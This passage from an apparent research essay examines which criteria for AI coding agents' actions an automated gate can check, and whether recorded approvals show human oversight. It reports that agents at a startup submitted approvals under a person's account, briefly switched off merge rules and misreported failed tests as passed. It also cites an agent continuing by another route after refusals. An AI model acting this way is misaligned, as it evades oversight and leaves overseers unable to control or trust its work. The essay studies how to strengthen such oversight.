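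Adding a deadline helps only partly. "Deliver within 30 days" has a definite moment of violation, but a monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Under the AI Act, for example, deployers must keep logs for six months, and a gate can do much to enforce this by refusing to delete logs newer than that. It can't enforce their duty to inform the authorities about a risk, because deployers violate that duty by doing nothing. The company needs a reminder and a person responsible for informing the authorities.

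When a gate can't enforce the real criterion, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. For example, Schneider notes that no monitor can forbid exactly the information leaks and nothing else, but a monitor can forbid a larger set of actions that includes every leak. The stricter rule also blocks harmless work, as the NOMOS rule did on the Slack tasks.

### Criteria that need several runs

Equal treatment fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose another agent at the lending company decides whether to ask loan applicants for extra documents. Two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, but different nationalities. The agent asks one for three months of bank statements and the other for nothing. Company policy allows either decision, so each trace passes every check when judged alone, and the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the two traces.

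Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the general theory of requirements like this. Let T be the set of all executions that a system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of permitted executions, and the system complies if all its executions are in that set, written T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a collection of permitted *sets* of executions, and the system complies if its whole set is one of them, written T ∈ H. For the document requests, T is permitted if this condition holds for every two executions t and t′ in it:

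facts(t) = facts(t′) ⟹ decision(t) = decision(t′)

Here "facts" covers everything that may legitimately affect the decision, and leaves out nationality.

Clarkson and Schneider's examples concern confidentiality and performance. One requires the average response time over all executions to be under a second. A single slow execution doesn't violate this requirement if enough others are fast, so no monitor can enforce it by judging each execution separately. A limit on the gap between two groups' loan refusal rates can't be enforced one decision at a time for the same reason.

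Fairness can still be checked, but the check needs more than one run. The lending company could record earlier decisions in a shared state like the one Kaptein and colleagues describe, and flag the second applicant's case when it differs from the first. But real applicants are almost never identical, so someone must decide which differences matter, and the comparison alone doesn't show which applicant the agent treated wrongly. The company could also rerun the agent on a copy of the application with only the nationality changed, repeating the test several times because an agent can give different answers to the same input. This is easier in testing than before every action.

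A gate may also make matters worse. Schneider's result implies that blocking more actions never causes a violation of a policy that a monitor can enforce. Clarkson and Schneider show that this guarantee fails for hyperproperties. In their example, a system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because that set is always 0 and 1. If the first two options are removed, every remaining execution reveals the secret, even though the original system could already produce each of them.

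A gate can also create unequal treatment that the agent alone would not have caused, for example by holding back loan offers to foreign addresses because they look suspicious. A company that wants fair outcomes therefore has to test the agent and its gates together.

### How much of a health-privacy law a program could check

The theory shows that limits exist, but not how many real requirements they affect. The best figures come from work on US privacy law. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates large parts of two laws into formal logic. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) covers customer data at banks and other financial institutions.

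Many provisions translated well into logic. For example, GLBA requires a financial institution to send its customers a privacy notice when the relationship begins and at least once a year afterwards, so a program can look for clear events and dates. DeYoung and colleagues left out the sections that set no operational requirements. One of these tells government agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for security but doesn't specify any. Another provision, in HIPAA, depends on whether an organisation *knew* of a pattern of violations by someone who received its data. The figures that follow therefore cover only the more concrete parts of the law.

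*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks an organisation's logs against 84 HIPAA clauses on sending health information. The algorithm marks each basic condition in a clause as true, false or unknown, then removes the conditions it has settled and leaves the rest for a later check or a human auditor.

In one simplified example, a patient asks for her medical record on day 3, and someone in the records department replies on day 11. The rule requires a reply as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The program can confirm the request and the sender's role, and that the reply met the 30-day deadline. The auditor must judge whether the message contained the record and whether the hospital could have replied earlier.

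The 84 clauses contain 881 basic conditions.

| Conditions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A program can settle them from logs and similar data | 303 | 34% |
| A program could also settle them after design changes, such as standard message formats | 402 | 46% |
| They still need human judgement | 176 | 20% |

A program could therefore settle 80% of the conditions after fairly modest changes. It could settle a much smaller share of whole clauses, because one unsettled condition can leave a clause undecided. Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every condition in only 17 of the 84 clauses. In another 24 it could settle at least 80% of the conditions, and in 29 more at least half. In 6 clauses it could settle none, though 5 of these have only one condition. So about four-fifths of the clauses contain a condition that a person may need to settle. An auditor won't always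 have to do so. If a patient has consented to a disclosure, for instance, its exact purpose may no longer matter.

These figures are estimates from the text of the law, and they weight a clause that rarely applies the same as one that applies every day. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a better estimate would need real data. A later paper, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that in tests on simulated logs, an implementation was fast enough for practical use. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle, but the test doesn't show how much work would be left for a hospital's auditors.

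The 80% also depends on accurate labels. In another example from Garg and colleagues, the sender labels each message with the patient's name, the type of information and the purpose, and the program reads those labels. The researchers warn that the labels may not match what the message contains. If an agent writes the labels, the program is checking the agent's description of its own action.

Many of the remaining conditions concern what somebody believed. HIPAA lets a hospital give information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious. *Regret Minimizing Audits* argues that nobody can, in general, check such a belief mechanically, either when the message goes out or in a later audit, and that human auditors have to inspect the evidence. That paper was about conventional software, whereas a language model can now read a doctor's notes and judge whether they support the suspicion,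 but only if the doctor wrote down the reasons.

Garg and colleagues designed their algorithm for audits after the event. It can run as a live monitor only if the policy has no subjective conditions or future duties and the logs of the past are complete. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues report in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* that live monitoring uses less time and memory than a later audit, but that the live techniques then available could handle fewer kinds of policy. Fewer criteria can therefore be checked as an agent acts than in a later audit.

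### Sorting the criteria for software actions

Together, the rubric, the theory and the HIPAA figures suggest sorting common criteria for software actions as follows. The second column refers to each criterion in its full sense, not to a narrower question a company might substitute for it.

| Criterion | Checkable on one action? | What a gate can establish | What it leaves open, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
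| Authorisation | Yes | The agent has permission for this action on this resource | Whether the company should have given that permission |
| Required tests | Yes | The named tests passed on this exact version of the code | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Presence of a log or label | Yes | The record exists and has the required fields | Whether it is accurate, and whether anyone can use it |
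| Spending limits | Yes | This amount plus earlier spending is within the limit | Whether the purchase was worth making |
| Reversibility | Partly | A backup exists and a trial restore worked | Whether people outside the company have already acted on the result |
| Data minimisation | Partly | Which labelled fields of personal data the action reads or sends | Whether the purpose requires them |
| Scope of the task | Partly | The action stays within a list of permitted files and systems | Whether a permitted step served the task, or an unlisted one would have |
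| Proportionality | Mostly not | Someone has stated a benefit and a risk | Whether the benefit justifies the risk, for which there is no agreed scale |
| Fairness | Mostly not | The action doesn't directly use a protected characteristic | How the agent treats comparable people in other runs |
| Contestability | Mostly not | A decision letter explains how to appeal | Whether someone with authority will reconsider the decision, which happens later |
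| Effect on third parties | Mostly not | Which recipients the action names | Who else it affects, because those people may not appear in the trace |

The first four can be checked because each requirement is narrow, but passing them is limited evidence that an action meets the broader aims behind them. For example, an approval can be recorded without real oversight, and a log can exist without making an action understandable.

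For data minimisation and scope, a check can often prove a violation but not compliance. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) explains why for rules that restrict data use to a stated purpose. The auditor works out everything that someone pursuing only that purpose could have done. If the logged behaviour is not among these possibilities, the person being audited violated the rule; otherwise, the auditor knows only that the person behaved *as though* following it.

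According to the paper, this gap matters little, which is true for a single harmless step. If a coding agent opens the payroll database while rewording error messages, no sensible plan for the task explains it, and a gate can stop it. But if the agent edits the logging code, the edit fits the task even if a planted instruction prompted it, so the gate has to check what the edit will do.

The four criteria at the bottom of the table are hard to check for different reasons, so they need different methods. Checking fairness requires comparing runs, which the company can do in testing and periodic audits. Effects on third parties usually depend on facts outside the trace, so someone has to ask the people concerned. The company can test contestability by filing trial appeals and seeing what happens. Judging proportionality requires a person with the authority to weigh the benefit against the risk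 and give reasons.

A company can also make a criterion easier to check by changing its systems, as the standard message formats did for HIPAA. It could label every database field that holds personal data and list the fields that each outside firm may receive. A gate could then check precisely whether a change sends only permitted fields to permitted firms. Somebody still has to judge what each firm needs, but only once, when writing the list, rather than for every pull request.

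### Sorting the loan-application change

For the lending company's pull request, the gate can confirm on its own that the agent is allowed to propose changes to this service, that the tests passed on this version, and that a trace exists.

It is less clear whether removing the column is within the task's scope. Removing an unused column is a kind of tidying, but many engineers would not expect a request to tidy up the service to include changes to the customer database. A rule limiting the task to the service's own files would make the agent stop and ask before removing the column. The company could also use Koch's design layer by denying this agent permission to alter database tables. The gate would then never have to check whether a particular deletion was within the task.

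The gate handles fairness worst. The pull request doesn't itself treat anyone unequally, but it could later prevent the compliance department from comparing thousands of past loan decisions, and the department could then miss a pattern of discrimination. Contestability could suffer too. If the column holds a figure that an earlier scoring model used, a rejected applicant may need that figure to challenge the decision. A reviewer would not find either problem by reading the code more carefully.

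Proportionality can be just as hard to judge. The company would have to weigh faster diagnosis of errors against sending customers' email addresses to another firm, and the two have no common unit. But using the internal customer number instead gives nearly the same benefit with much less exposure, which makes the comparison mostly unnecessary. A gate can't settle whether a risk is proportionate, but it can require the agent to look for a less intrusive alternative before anyone has to decide, and in many ordinary cases that will be enough.

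### How far automation can go

Supporters of automation can reply that "fair" and "proportionate" seem uncheckable only because nobody has broken them into small enough questions. Some evidence for this view comes from Pitis and colleagues, who estimate that the 3,685-word base instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 break down into hundreds of small checks. The HIPAA figures also support it, since better message formats raised the share of checkable conditions from 34% to 80%.

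Splitting a criterion into smaller questions works well when each question is factual and the rule for combining the answers is known, but less well when the answers have to be weighed against each other. For example, a company could split proportionality into three questions: whether the change has a stated purpose, whether it uses personal data, and whether the agent considered an alternative. A change with no stated purpose clearly fails. But the answers to all three questions can be satisfactory for a change that puts thousands of people at risk for a trivial gain.

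A second reply is that a model can supply the judgement. This works when the model has the relevant material and competent people would mostly agree on the answer. For example, a model can notice that the code already has a customer number and so doesn't need the email address. Accuracy is still a problem, as the verifiers missed many plain violations on the insurance calls. Better models may fix that, but better reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

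A model with tools could find some of those facts. It could search the compliance department's files for the column's name, write to the analyst who runs the bias check, or rerun another agent with an applicant's nationality changed. This is the strongest argument against treating Koch's rubric as permanent, because what a gate can observe depends on what the company lets it access. But these searches would add delay and give the checker access to far more personal data than the agent it checks.

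Companies can also automate gradually by learning from human decisions. In *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, software analyzes the audit log and proposes small pieces of policy. When an auditor accepts a piece, the software applies it to later cases. The paper proves that, for a general class of policies based on attributes of the data and the people involved, the auditor eventually has nothing left to review. In a case study with synthetic medical records and HIPAA, this process produced a policy quickly.

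The proof assumes that the auditor can tell whether a proposed piece is correct. That is reasonable for a rule such as "nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward", but less so for proportionality, where the decisive circumstance may be new each time. The case for automation is convincing for data minimisation and scope, and for effects on third parties when a checker can identify those parties. It is weak for proportionality, and it holds for fairness only if the checker can compare runs.

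### A study that could settle the question

The disagreement is partly about facts, so a suitable study could resolve much of it. Researchers would collect real changes made by coding agents at several companies and follow their effects for perhaps a year. Two independent panels of experts would judge each change on each criterion with access to all the evidence, including the affected departments and later complaints. A third group of experts and the automated system would judge the same changes using only the information available to a gate before the action.

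| Result for a criterion | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The two fully informed panels often disagree | There is no settled answer to automate, and the company must first decide what the criterion requires |
| The panels agree, but experts with only the gate's information often get it wrong | The gate lacks facts, and a better model with the same information would not help much |
| Those experts get it right, but the automated system doesn't | The system's judgement is the problem, and a better model could solve it |
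| The automated system does as well as the fully informed panels | The criterion is checkable, and Koch's low rating for criteria of that kind is wrong |

Koch's argument implies that proportionality and fairness would mostly produce one of the first two results. Supporters of automation should expect the third result now and the fourth soon. To test fairness, the researchers would have to give everyone sets of comparable runs as well as single changes. Otherwise, the study would assume the answer it is meant to find.

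The study would need many real violations. Even if the system passed none of 300 violations of a criterion, the researchers could be 95% confident only that its false-pass rate was below about 1%. Serious violations are rare, so a single company might take years to collect that many. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, people would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, which for many policies is a question for regulators and organisations as much as for engineers.

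## Whether a recorded approval shows human oversight

A check on human oversight may measure whether an approval exists, whether a person made the decision, or whether that person understood the change and could have stopped it. A program can immediately detect an approval on a pull request, which can make oversight look like one of the easier criteria to check. The three measurements relate differently to the abilities that people should have under Article 14 of the AI Act.

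| What the check measures | Evidence that could show it | Article 14 abilities it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| An approval exists | The platform's record of an account, a version of the code and a time | None directly; it shows only that the process had a point at which someone could refuse |
| A person made the decision | An approval from an account that no agent can use | Choosing to use, disregard or override the agent's output |
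| The person understood the change and could have stopped it | Correct answers about its effects, deliberate flaws that the reviewer caught, refusals that took effect | Knowing the agent's limits, spotting anomalies, resisting automation bias, interpreting output, overriding and halting |

Suppose the second engineer's account at the lending company approves the pull request. If her own agent submitted the approval without asking her, no person made the decision. If she read "improve error logging" and clicked approve, she made the decision without knowing that the change would send customers' email addresses outside the company. She might also understand the change fully but approve it because her manager punishes delays.

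Someone may also have reviewed a change that has no recorded approval. For example, an engineer may read every line in her editor before the pull request exists, which leaves no record of her review.

According to Farrag and Saber, an approval records that a party with authority acted, but not what that party understood. The coding tools' terms make the user responsible for checking the output, but nothing in the documentation Farrag and Saber collected records that the user did so. They also point out that this gap existed before agents. In a study at Microsoft a decade ago, only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects.

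### The Bashi AI study

The best evidence on how an approval differs from a person's decision comes from Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the company's technical lead, compares GitHub's records of 786 pull requests merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of the company's coding agents. Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a firm protects its customers' data. Under SOC 2, a company is expected to authorise, test and approve its changes, but it doesn't need two people to do this. Bashi chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

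The team consisted of Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session coordinated the work and merged it, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which also had permission to change the merge rules. At least 657 of the 786 pull requests involved agents, judging by explicit markers or by whether they came from his account.

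Manji defines a "core gate property" and recomputes it for every merge from GitHub's records, without assuming that GitHub enforced its own rules. The algorithm works like this:

1. Find the pull request's final version, meaning its last commit before the merge.
2. Collect the valid approvals that accounts other than the author's gave before the merge. Ignore any that GitHub dismissed or that a later review by the same account replaced.
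3. Test whether at least one of them names the final version.
4. Collect every run of the required test on that version that started before the merge, and take the latest.
5. Test whether that run succeeded and finished before the merge.
6. The property holds if both tests pass.

An agent can change the code after an approval, so it matters that the approval names the version. The timing matters too, because a test that passes after the merge can't justify the merge. But the algorithm compares only account names, so it can't distinguish the technical lead from a session logged in as him.

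| Period and destination | Merges | Valid approval of the final version | Required test passed on it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

(These counts leave out the 63 pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies.)

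From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch passed. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub showed these approvals as ordinary reviews by a colleague. In 57 of the 71 merges, the engineer's pull request was also marked as involving an agent, so one agent had at least helped to write the change and another had submitted the approval.

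For some of the 71 changes, the approval passed on a decision Manji had made. He had left the other decisions to the session. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

The other 192 merges relied on the engineers' approvals, but those approvals don't show that people reviewed the changes unaided. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, after which the engineer checks their findings and decides. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both approvals without the condition, and both pull requests merged through the lead's account with the figure still uncorrected.

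### How the agents switched enforcement off

The access that let Bashi's agents approve changes also let them suspend the approval rule. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and then restored it. On 29 September, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and put the rule back ten seconds later. From 30 September, during a security clean-up that the team had logged as an emergency, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on afterwards.

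Eighteen merges in the transition period lacked the core gate property. Fourteen were approved only afterwards, and four were never approved. On 1 October, the merge script also logged four merges as having passed their tests because it read a summary status instead of the required test. Three had actually failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

An agent also merged seven linked pull requests into one another in 58 seconds on 14 October. It merged six of them before their tests had started and with approvals of outdated versions. This broke no rule, because Bashi protected only its main and production branches. The combined change then got a fresh approval and passed a test before it entered the main branch. An auditor would see all seven merges attributed to the technical lead, although the agent had carried them out.

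These failures don't require an AI, since any administrator can share a password or switch off a rule for ten seconds. Manji thinks agents mainly made such things routine, and the evidence fits that. It also shows why a company should check the history of its merge rules as well as the approvals, because a monthly inspection of the settings would probably have found enforcement switched on.

The study covers one startup with one repository and three people. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights and chose which incidents to report. The only surviving transcripts come from his own machine and date from 14 September onward. The enforced period lasted two weeks, and both engineers who answered his survey work under him. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The study doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it does prove that a repository can pass a two-person check on every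 merge without evidence that two people were involved. Manji had little reason to exaggerate this, since the approvals at issue are his own.

### What public repositories show

Larger studies have to use public records, mostly from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agent and human pull requests within the same set of about 280 repositories. Among resolved pull requests, 9.6% of those from agents were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of those from humans.

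Two minutes on GitHub is too short to review most changes seriously, but the review may have happened earlier. Someone who has just watched an agent work may merge the result immediately, and repository owners or members launched at least 44% of the agent pull requests and wrote 28% of the human ones. Russo also classified pull requests as human by excluding known agents and bots, so some of those may be agents' work.

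Whether agent pull requests seem under-reviewed depends heavily on the comparison. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent ones and 35% of the human ones had none. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent pull requests in those repositories and 31% of the human ones. However, the kind of participation differed. About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests gave instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human ones.

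The trend is also disputed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human pull requests. However, in 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had launched the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent pull requests therefore get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For separation of duties, the developer should count as the author. GitHub applies this rule to its own cloud agent, so approval from the person who asked for a change doesn't count towards the required reviews.

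### The 0.07% figure

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests by five coding tools, nearly all from 2025, to look for merges that no person had authorised. Their results seem reassuring. An automated account carried out 54 merges, but 33 of these followed a review that the paper attributes to a person. That leaves 21 merges apparently without human authorisation, or 0.07% of all the pull requests (roughly 0.09% of those that merged).

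Chung and Hassan call 0.07% an upper bound on autonomous merging, because a person may have set up the automation behind some of the 21 cases. The figure is an upper bound only if a person controls every account they label as human. They label an account as an agent if GitHub marks it as a bot or its name contains a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and they label every other account as human.

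Applied to Bashi, that method would classify the lead's account as human. The account made 317 merges from 28 September onwards, and agent sessions demonstrably issued 262 of them. The method would miss all 262 and count the 71 agent-submitted approvals as human review. The 0.07% can therefore be far too low, though it can also be too high for the reason Chung and Hassan give.

This could have happened in their data. About 70% of the pull requests came from OpenAI's coding agent, which, according to Russo, opens them through the account of the developer who launched it. Few agents in 2025 merged their own work by default, so the true figure for that year may well have been small. But the logs can't confirm that, and the figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code. Chung and Hassan note that a thirty-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look identical in their data.

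### How carefully people read agents' requests

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people do push back when they are asked at a point where their opinion matters.

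To measure attention directly, a research firm hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

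Anthropic published these results to justify making that classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Still, the commands were obvious and the catch rate was one in seven, so more motivated reviewers could do much better and still miss many of them.

Reviewers were more careful in two academic experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the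 unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it had filled the report with raw data that the user didn't want shared.

| Experiment and what reviewers saw | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary prompts | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan: a prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
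| Hossain: short description of the action | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain: exact details of the action | 20 | 6 of 12 | 56.7% |
| Hossain: details, user's instructions and full log | 20 | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain: the same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks and people differ too much for a ranking, but the third column suggests one reason for the gap. When half the requests are bad, reviewers soon learn to look for bad ones. Bad requests are rare in real work, so Anthropic's design is the most realistic of the three in this respect, and the academic results are probably too optimistic.

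Better information helped in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but the median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence view, compared with 16 with the short description, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The improvement from the full log to the consequence view could be due to chance. Participants wrongly approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps, whether they saw the full log or the consequence view.

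Real prompts are often closer to the worst of these versions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't let the user judge the effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### Whether reviewers tire

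Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% happened within a session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change over months, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories did not rise over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

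Habituation would explain this, but so would better agents. All the tools were updated in 2025, and Yu, Jia and colleagues did not measure code quality. They argue for habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, since reviewers also comment less when they find nothing wrong. A follow-up analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same pattern after allowing for the size of the code change, but it used the same dataset. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

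The number of approval requests is the more practical concern, since companies control it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person. Reviewing routine requests leaves less attention for dangerous ones. Reviewers in that study agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it is difficult to choose which actions to refer.

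A rule that cancels approvals when the code changes is sensible because it keeps them tied to the right version, but it also adds to reviewers' load and gives them practice in approving without reading. In Bashi, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals from 28 September because the code had changed, and in 29 of those cases the change was only an update from the main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged contribution again took almost no effort.

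At the largest scale, people can't look at most of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, of which people review about 50.

### The defence of approvals

An approval can be useful even if reviewers don't catch most mistakes, because it names someone who must answer for the change. An engineer who knows that her name will be on a deletion has a reason to ask about backups, and the company knows whom to ask afterwards. This works only if the named person made the decision and had a real chance to judge it. Otherwise, the approval just gives the company someone to blame. Farrag and Saber cite an older term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the responsibility for a system they barely controlled.

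A second defence is that companies ask for approval too often, and people would pay attention if they received only a few important requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which fits this view, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

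Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts can't be relied on to make people pay closer attention. One group set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Having written a rule may have made them feel that the matter was under control. The groups' approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" for a type of action saw no prompt for it.

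In Anthropic's test, tired human testers added almost nothing to an automated check for obviously dangerous commands. They stopped 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through. People are more likely to add something when they have information that the software lacks. Both Bashi engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated run had passed.

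### Establishing that a person decided

The first fix is to give agents their own accounts. At Bashi this would have made the 71 approvals identifiable as coming from agents, but they would still have counted, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji proposes a code-owners file that lists only people, and a rule that a code owner must approve. Agents could still comment, and could merge once a person had approved, but only people could change the merge rules.

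The lending company should also record who decided, and the agent must not be able to write that record. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the person approve from an account that no agent can log in to. For dangerous changes, the company could also require the reviewer to touch a physical security key, which would show that someone was present but not that they were thinking about the change. A reviewer whose approval is conditional should submit it as a request for changes, because the gate would otherwise let the change through even if the condition isn't met.

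Manji has not tested most of these measures. Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using his account.

### Testing what the reviewer understood

LLVM's rule that contributors should be able to answer questions about their work could be adapted to check a reviewer's understanding. The lending company's gate could require the second engineer to say which outside firm will receive customer data once the change is live, and block the change if she answers "none". The questions have to vary and concern effects, because reviewers would soon tick a box labelled "I have read this change" as reflexively as they click to approve. One drawback is that a reviewer who has to explain the logging may spend less time on the deleted column.

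The harmless test changes that reveal a broken automated attester can also be used to test human reviewers, provided that they look like real pull requests and the system withdraws them before they can merge. Anthropic's experiment tested hired strangers in this way. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies use deliberate flaws to measure whether their monitors and human reviewers catch problems. The resulting catch rate is much better evidence of oversight than a count of approvals, but a reliable estimate takes a fair number of cases. A team that caught all 20 of its test flaws could still be missing up to 14% of such flaws in general, at 95% confidence.

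Review times are easier to check in the meantime. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work is more complicated. It also recommends rotating reviewers and choosing ones who don't benefit from the approval. However, a new reviewer knows less about the code.

None of this tests whether a refusal works. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that after they refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. The lending company should therefore occasionally refuse a test deployment and confirm that nothing reaches production. It should also practise halting a deployment halfway, which is the part of Article 14 that an approval before the merge doesn't cover.

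A trial at working companies could resolve most of the disagreement about reviewers' attention. Researchers would plant flaws at a low rate among agents' real pull requests and randomly vary how many requests each reviewer receives, what the screen shows, and whether the reviewer has to answer a question. Agents would have separate accounts, so that any approval from a person's account was given by a person. An automated reviewer would judge the same changes. To distinguish a catch rate of 15% from one of 30%, each group would need about 120 planted flaws, and more if the same people reviewed several of them.

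If reviewers with few requests caught most of the flaws and busy ones caught few, a recorded approval would be good evidence of oversight below a certain volume, and each company could find its own limit. If even lightly loaded reviewers missed most flaws, approvals would still show who is answerable, but companies could no longer count them as a safeguard. The most useful measure may be the number of flaws that people catch and the automated reviewer misses, because a company would lose that protection if it removed human approval.

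## Whether logs, labels and stated reasons make an action transparent

People use "transparency" for at least four things, and an action can have some without the others. For example, the lending company's pull request could carry a label showing that an agent wrote it, a full log of the agent's steps and a reason for every edit, but a customer whose email address later went to the log firm would still know nothing about it.

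| Meaning | Main texts that ask for it | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that an AI acted | AI Act, Articles 50 and 26; some open-source policies | Whether a label or notice is present | Whether an unlabelled change is human work |
| A record of what the AI did | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26; ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the required entries exist and still match their fingerprints | Whether something important happened outside the log |
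| An explanation of why | AI Act, Articles 13 and 86; NIST framework | Whether an explanation exists, and whether some of the facts in it are true | Whether those reasons drove the action |
| Information that lets an affected person respond | AI Act, Article 86, in part; GDPR | Whether a notice went out with a contact and a reference number | Whether anyone will act on a complaint |

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that seriously affects them, if the deployer based it on a listed high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender could answer a rejected applicant by citing her debts and the scoring rule, without claiming anything about what happened inside a model. The customer with the exposed address has no right to an explanation under Article 86,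 because the company didn't use the coding agent's output to make a decision about her.

### Labels on commits

A commit is a saved set of code changes with a message attached. Contributors can end the message with a line such as `Assisted-By: Claude Code`, which both people and programs can read. The Apache Software Foundation introduced a `Generated-by` line for naming the tool in 2023 as a recommendation, and its *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* still calls using it "a recommended practice". The OpenInfra Foundation's *AI Policy* adopted the same line and made a label mandatory whenever AI tools "materially shape a contribution". Manita and Amari point out that making a copied rule stricter is unusual, since organisations tend to weaken the rules they copy.

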